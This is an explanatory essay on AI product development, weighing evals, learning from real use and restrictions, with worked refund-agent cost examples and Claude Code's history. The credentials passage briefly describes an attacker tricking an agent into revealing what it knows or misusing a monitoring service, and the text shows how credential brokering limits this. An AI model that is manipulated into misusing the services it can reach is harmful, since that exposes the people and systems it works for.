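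Many teams put evals off because they imagine having to write 100 or 1,000 examples first. *We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too* recommends starting with about five examples and crude metrics, then improving both over time. As a minimum, Husain and Shankar describe one expert spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast with the two of them, puts upkeep at 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. This is far less than the 60–80% of development time they reported for their own projects, but the larger figure covers development rather than upkeep.

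Evals written early can still be wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some of its tasks were also ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. A product team that trusted the first score could have spent weeks trying to improve a model that already worked.

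### Releasing early and learning from use

Real customers ask for things that nobody thought to test, and their behaviour shows whether the product is useful to them. Stored test cases can only approximate those requests and that behaviour.

*When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines how well offline evals, which run on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees a change, approximate the results of A/B tests. Teams at Spotify, where Schultzberg works, want to skip slow A/B tests and decide from these evals alone. This can work, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop holding. The link between evals and user behaviour is also difficult to measure. In Schultzberg's example, noise makes an eval appear to explain 24% of the variation in online results when it actually explains 60%, so a team could discard a useful eval. Even at 60%,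 much of the variation has other causes, so a change that raises the eval score could still make the product worse for users.

Unlike evals, learning from use exposes people to the product's failures, and it can also be slow. Anthropic notes that an A/B test needs enough traffic and takes days or weeks, and that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains them. Feedback on a refund agent is also one-sided, since a customer who is refunded $62 for a $38 teapot has little reason to report it.

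### The dispute over Claude Code

In 2025, people who argued that AI products don't need evals cited a claim that Anthropic had built its coding agent, Claude Code, without any. Husain and Shankar responded in the podcast. According to the Lenny's Newsletter summary, the argument is misleading, and dogfooding (using one's own product at work) isn't enough for most AI products.

Statements from Claude Code's makers support part of each position. Anthropic writes that the product began with fast iteration on feedback from employees and outside users. The company added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concise replies and file edits, then for complex ones such as over-engineered code. In an interview published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, team member Thariq Shihipar said of the introduction of one early tool, "Back then we had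 fewer evals, so it was very dogfooding based."

The team still needs some evals, and it now has many. It runs the whole set on each new model before switching to it. It is also building evals for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. But it still learns from use. It releases new features first to Anthropic's employees and some early customers, then more widely only if enough of them use the feature and keep using it. Cat Wu, also on the team, told Willison that the team still isn't completely confident that a change to the system prompt improves the product.

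Claude Code's early history is good evidence that a team can make a lot of progress by relying on feedback, at least in favourable conditions. Anthropic's programmers were typical users of a coding tool, could run the code it wrote, and could report problems to the colleague who had built it. Early users also supervised the agent closely. Wu recalled reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refusing, so human approval caught mistakes that evals had not prevented. A shop's developers, by contrast, are not its customers and don't watch each refund. Claude Code also succeeded, and teams that skipped evals and failed are less likely to give interviews about it.

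### Restricting the system

A restriction can work even if nobody knows how the model will fail. With a $100 limit in the refund function, the team doesn't need a test case for every message that might produce a $6,200 refund, and the limit still holds after someone rewrites the prompt or changes the model.

Developers can restrict an agent without making it less capable. Wu described how Claude Code can use Datadog, a monitoring service, without holding its password or key. Separate software adds the credential when the agent sends a request. Someone who tricked the agent into revealing everything it knew would not get the credential, but might still get the agent to misuse the service. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, can have its own identity and credentials instead of borrowing an employee's, which makes its actions easier to audit.

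Other restrictions make the product less useful. If an agent may only draft refunds, staff still have to issue every one. Restrictions also do little to prevent harm from a product whose main output is information. A summariser with read-only access can't delete a file, but a manager can still read in its summary that a client agreed to a price the client actually refused.

### Cost of an error, speed of feedback and visible mistakes

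The three approaches suit different conditions. Learning from use is attractive when errors do little harm, users can spot them and the team hears about them quickly. Restrictions are more valuable the more harm a single error can do. Systematic evaluation matters most when neither users nor the team would otherwise notice errors.

| Product | Cost of a typical error | When the team hears of it | Can users spot it? | Reasonable starting point |
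|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant for the company's own engineers | Low if they can undo the change | Often the same day | Often, by running the code | Release it to colleagues |
| Refund agent | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Days later, or never | Yes, but they may benefit from it | Limit large refunds, then evaluate |
| Internal meeting summariser | A few minutes of someone's time | Often the same day | Yes, if they attended | Release it with links to the transcript |
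| Agent that reviews insurance claims | A financial loss or delayed treatment | Possibly months later | Often not | Evaluate with experts and keep human approval |

The team can change some of these conditions. In *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (2026), Husain argues that outputs developers find hard to verify are often hard for users to check too, and that teams should fix this before building evals. One example is an agent that answers questions about company data. If it replies only that net revenue was $4.21 million, a user has to redo the analysis to check the figure. A better version shows how it defined revenue, the intermediate figures, the query it ran and anything it could not verify.

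In another of Husain's examples, software drafts reports on workers' compensation claims. In the redesigned version, the software can't generate a report until a doctor has resolved the contradictions and open questions, each shown with a reference to its source page. Those references help only if the doctor checks them. Husain's examples are design sketches based on products he advised on, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how many more errors people catch.

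### A rule for the next hour

The AI Evals FAQ treats the decision to build an automated evaluator as a matter of costs and benefits. The same reasoning can cover the other kinds of work: spend the next hour where it removes the most expected loss, net of running costs. For a piece of work that takes several hours,

monthly return per hour = (monthly loss removed − monthly running cost) / hours of work

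Suppose a large retailer has a refund agent with no approval step. The agent handles 20,000 requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Those 400 errors cost an average of $40 each, so the retailer loses $16,000 a month. These figures are invented.

The retailer could spend 40 hours on the prompt, which would cut the error rate to 1.5%. This would prevent 100 errors and save $4,000 a month, or $100 for each hour of work.

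The retailer could instead require approval for refunds over $100. Errors on these refunds make up only 10% of all errors but 60% of the loss, or 40 errors and $9,600 a month. If reviewers catch 90% of that loss, they save $8,640. Suppose they check 1,000 refunds a month at three minutes each and cost $40 an hour. Their time costs $2,000, leaving a net saving of $6,640. If the approval screen also takes 40 hours to build, it saves $166 a month per hour of development, so the retailer should build it first. It would remain the better choice as long as it took less than about 66 hours to build.

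Doing both would save less than the combined $10,640, because reviewers would catch some of the errors that a better prompt would prevent. With approval in place, the remaining loss is $7,360 a month. If the new prompt still cuts every kind of error by a quarter, it saves only $1,840. The retailer therefore has to recalculate the savings after each piece of work.

If an internal summariser also produces 20,000 outputs a month and gets 2% wrong, but each error costs only $1, the total loss is $400 a month.

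| Work | Refund agent, net monthly saving | Summariser, net monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours on the prompt | $4,000 | $100 |
| Approval of the riskiest 5% of outputs | $6,640 | −$1,784 |
| 40 hours on the prompt after adding approval | $1,840 | Not worth considering |

At $100 an hour for an engineer's time, the prompt work on the summariser would take 40 months to pay for itself. Verint has to replace its models about every 12 months, so the prompt might need more work long before then. Approval would lose money every month, even if the riskiest outputs again caused 60% of the loss. Two hours spent adding links to the source could be a better investment. If the links helped readers catch mistakes sooner and halved the cost of each one, they would save $200 a month. That is $100 a month for each hour of work, the same return as the refund agent's prompt, but only for two hours of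 work.

Evaluation fits the rule less neatly because reading traces reduces losses only by helping developers choose what to fix. Suppose the retailer can't tell whether the prompt or the order lookup causes most of the small errors, and each would take 40 hours to fix. If it guesses, it has an even chance of wasting 40 hours, an expected waste of 20 hours. Reading 100 failed conversations at three minutes each takes five hours. If that reveals the main cause, evaluation is the best use of the next five hours. Once the cause is clear, more reading adds little until something changes.

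### Where the rule fails

The retailer's estimates may be wrong by enough to reverse the decision. If it measured the 2% error rate on 200 requests, it found only four errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which would put the monthly loss between $4,000 and $40,000.

The 90% catch rate is even more doubtful. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, only 13.6% of testers rejected a dangerous command. If the retailer's reviewers did no better, they would save about $1,300 a month and cost $2,000. They would need to catch about 21% of the loss from large refunds to cover their cost, and 62.5% to match the prompt work. The retailer could test whether they do by planting a few known mistakes among the refunds.

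Another reason the prompt's saving would be hard to confirm is that the retailer would need about 10,800 requests per version to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1.5% one. That is more than half a month's traffic for each version. Reviewers, by contrast, can record every wrong refund they stop.

The rule is even harder to apply when harm is rare but severe. Suppose the agent might tell a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe to keep using, and the resulting injury would cost $2 million. At one such injury per million requests, the expected loss is $40,000 a month, far more than the loss from any other error. At one per ten million, it is $4,000, equal to the saving from the prompt work. No affordable test can tell these rates apart, since even three million successful cases would only suggest a rate below one in a million. The average also doesn't reflect the effect of a single injury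 on a small company that couldn't pay $2 million. Restricting what the agent handles is easier to justify here than relying on a calculation. The shop could send every message that mentions an injury, a shock or a fire to staff, and accept the extra work.

The $40 also includes only the retailer's loss, and some errors cost other people more. If the agent wrongly refuses a $62 refund, the retailer keeps the money, so the error looks like a gain. A team that follows the rule should count the customer's loss too.

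The team should meet its legal duties first, then apply the rule to the hours that remain. If the law requires the shop to protect customers' data or refund faulty goods, the shop must do so even if compliance costs more than the expected fine.

### What stronger models and coding agents change

Newer models need fewer instructions, but the work on prompts shrinks less than their length does. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its most advanced models but kept the full version for older ones, so it now maintains different prompts for different models. Shihipar said the reduction took "a bunch of evals to build". A team that uses a cheaper model for easy requests may also have to keep detailed instructions for it.

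The remaining instructions still take judgement. Claude Code's prompt used to require the model to verify every user interface change, even if someone had asked only for a quick wording fix. The team rewrote the rule so that the model runs the app after larger changes. Wu then doubted the new version too, because it doesn't define "large" and because small changes might also need testing.

Coding agents can now write many of the tests, as the automatic test generator for agent harnesses showed. Vendors are extending this to evals. Trivedy (2026), in *Towards Automating Eval Engineering*, presents a LangChain tool that reads a product's code and traces, then proposes abilities to test. The user comments on the proposals and approves each eval. Arize's *How we used evals and an AI agent* describes a coding agent that ran evals on a newsletter generator, changed the code and repeated the process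 by itself, but people had supplied the evals it used to improve the newsletter. Both companies sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in making the work look easy.

Husain (2026) is more sceptical. *Claude's new auto eval tool* reports a trial of an Anthropic plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin suggested several possible failures and prompted Husain and a colleague, Isaac Flath, to choose one for an eval before they had read any conversations. They took its recommendation, the rules for transferring calls, without knowing whether transfers were a real problem.

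The plugin then had them read long conversations in text files and report wrong labels in a separate chat. It built a web page for this when they asked for one. Its evaluator combined four checks into one result, although only one of them needed an LLM judge and code could handle the other three. If each check passed 95% of the time, independently of the others, the combined result would pass about 81% of the time and wouldn't show which check had failed.

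The plugin also found problems that other automatic tools had missed, including faults in transferring callers to people. Husain said it performed better than any other single-pass issue-finding tool he had seen, but decided not to use it for now. The trial covered one product and an early version of the plugin, which its developer told Husain he would update. Husain has also published a competing set of tools with Shankar. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) make the same complaint about eval tools in general, saying that these tools push teams towards full automation before anyone has looked at the data.

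Both sides accept a division in which the agent drafts and a person decides. For example, hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) allows a model to suggest prompt changes but leaves the final labels and the search for root causes to people.

This division shifts the work towards people who know the customers. In the 23-hour plan for evaluating the refund assistant, the engineer and the support lead each worked 11.5 hours. If a coding agent cut the engineer's time by 80%, the total would fall to 13.8 hours, and the support lead's share would rise from 50% to 83%. When asked whether Anthropic would build more eval tools, Wu similarly said that the main constraint was how long customers take to create good evals.

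Teams can also require less human approval if they check what replaces it. At first, people reviewed every change to Claude Code. Over more than six months, the team identified files where automatic review caught every problem, and stopped reviewing those by hand. If a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the evals for the automatic reviewer. A designated owner still reviews changes to the core of the product, where mistakes are more serious.

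Some of the time saved goes into more ambitious work. Wu said that taking a feature from idea to completion used to take six to twelve months and now takes perhaps a week, and that an internal version of Claude Tag produces 65% of the code changes her product engineering team accepts. These are the company's figures about its own products, and a count of changes doesn't measure how people spend their hours. Shihipar advises programmers who miss their old work to attempt something harder.

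Harder tasks can make existing evals obsolete. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code review startup, was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the startup's tests used single attempts at coding problems and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo had to develop new evals to see the improvement. Ryhl (2026) argues in *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets* that current evaluation methods are insufficient for agents that work for hours on complex tasks.

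They can also cancel the savings from a better model. Suppose a new model halves the retailer's error rate to 1%, which cuts the original monthly loss from $16,000 to $8,000. The retailer then lets the agent settle 2,000 disputes with suppliers each month, and the agent gets 3% of them wrong at a cost of $200 each. Those 60 errors cost $12,000, which raises the total loss to $20,000. The retailer may still benefit overall if the agent saves enough staff time. By the allocation rule, most of the next hours should go to the disputes.
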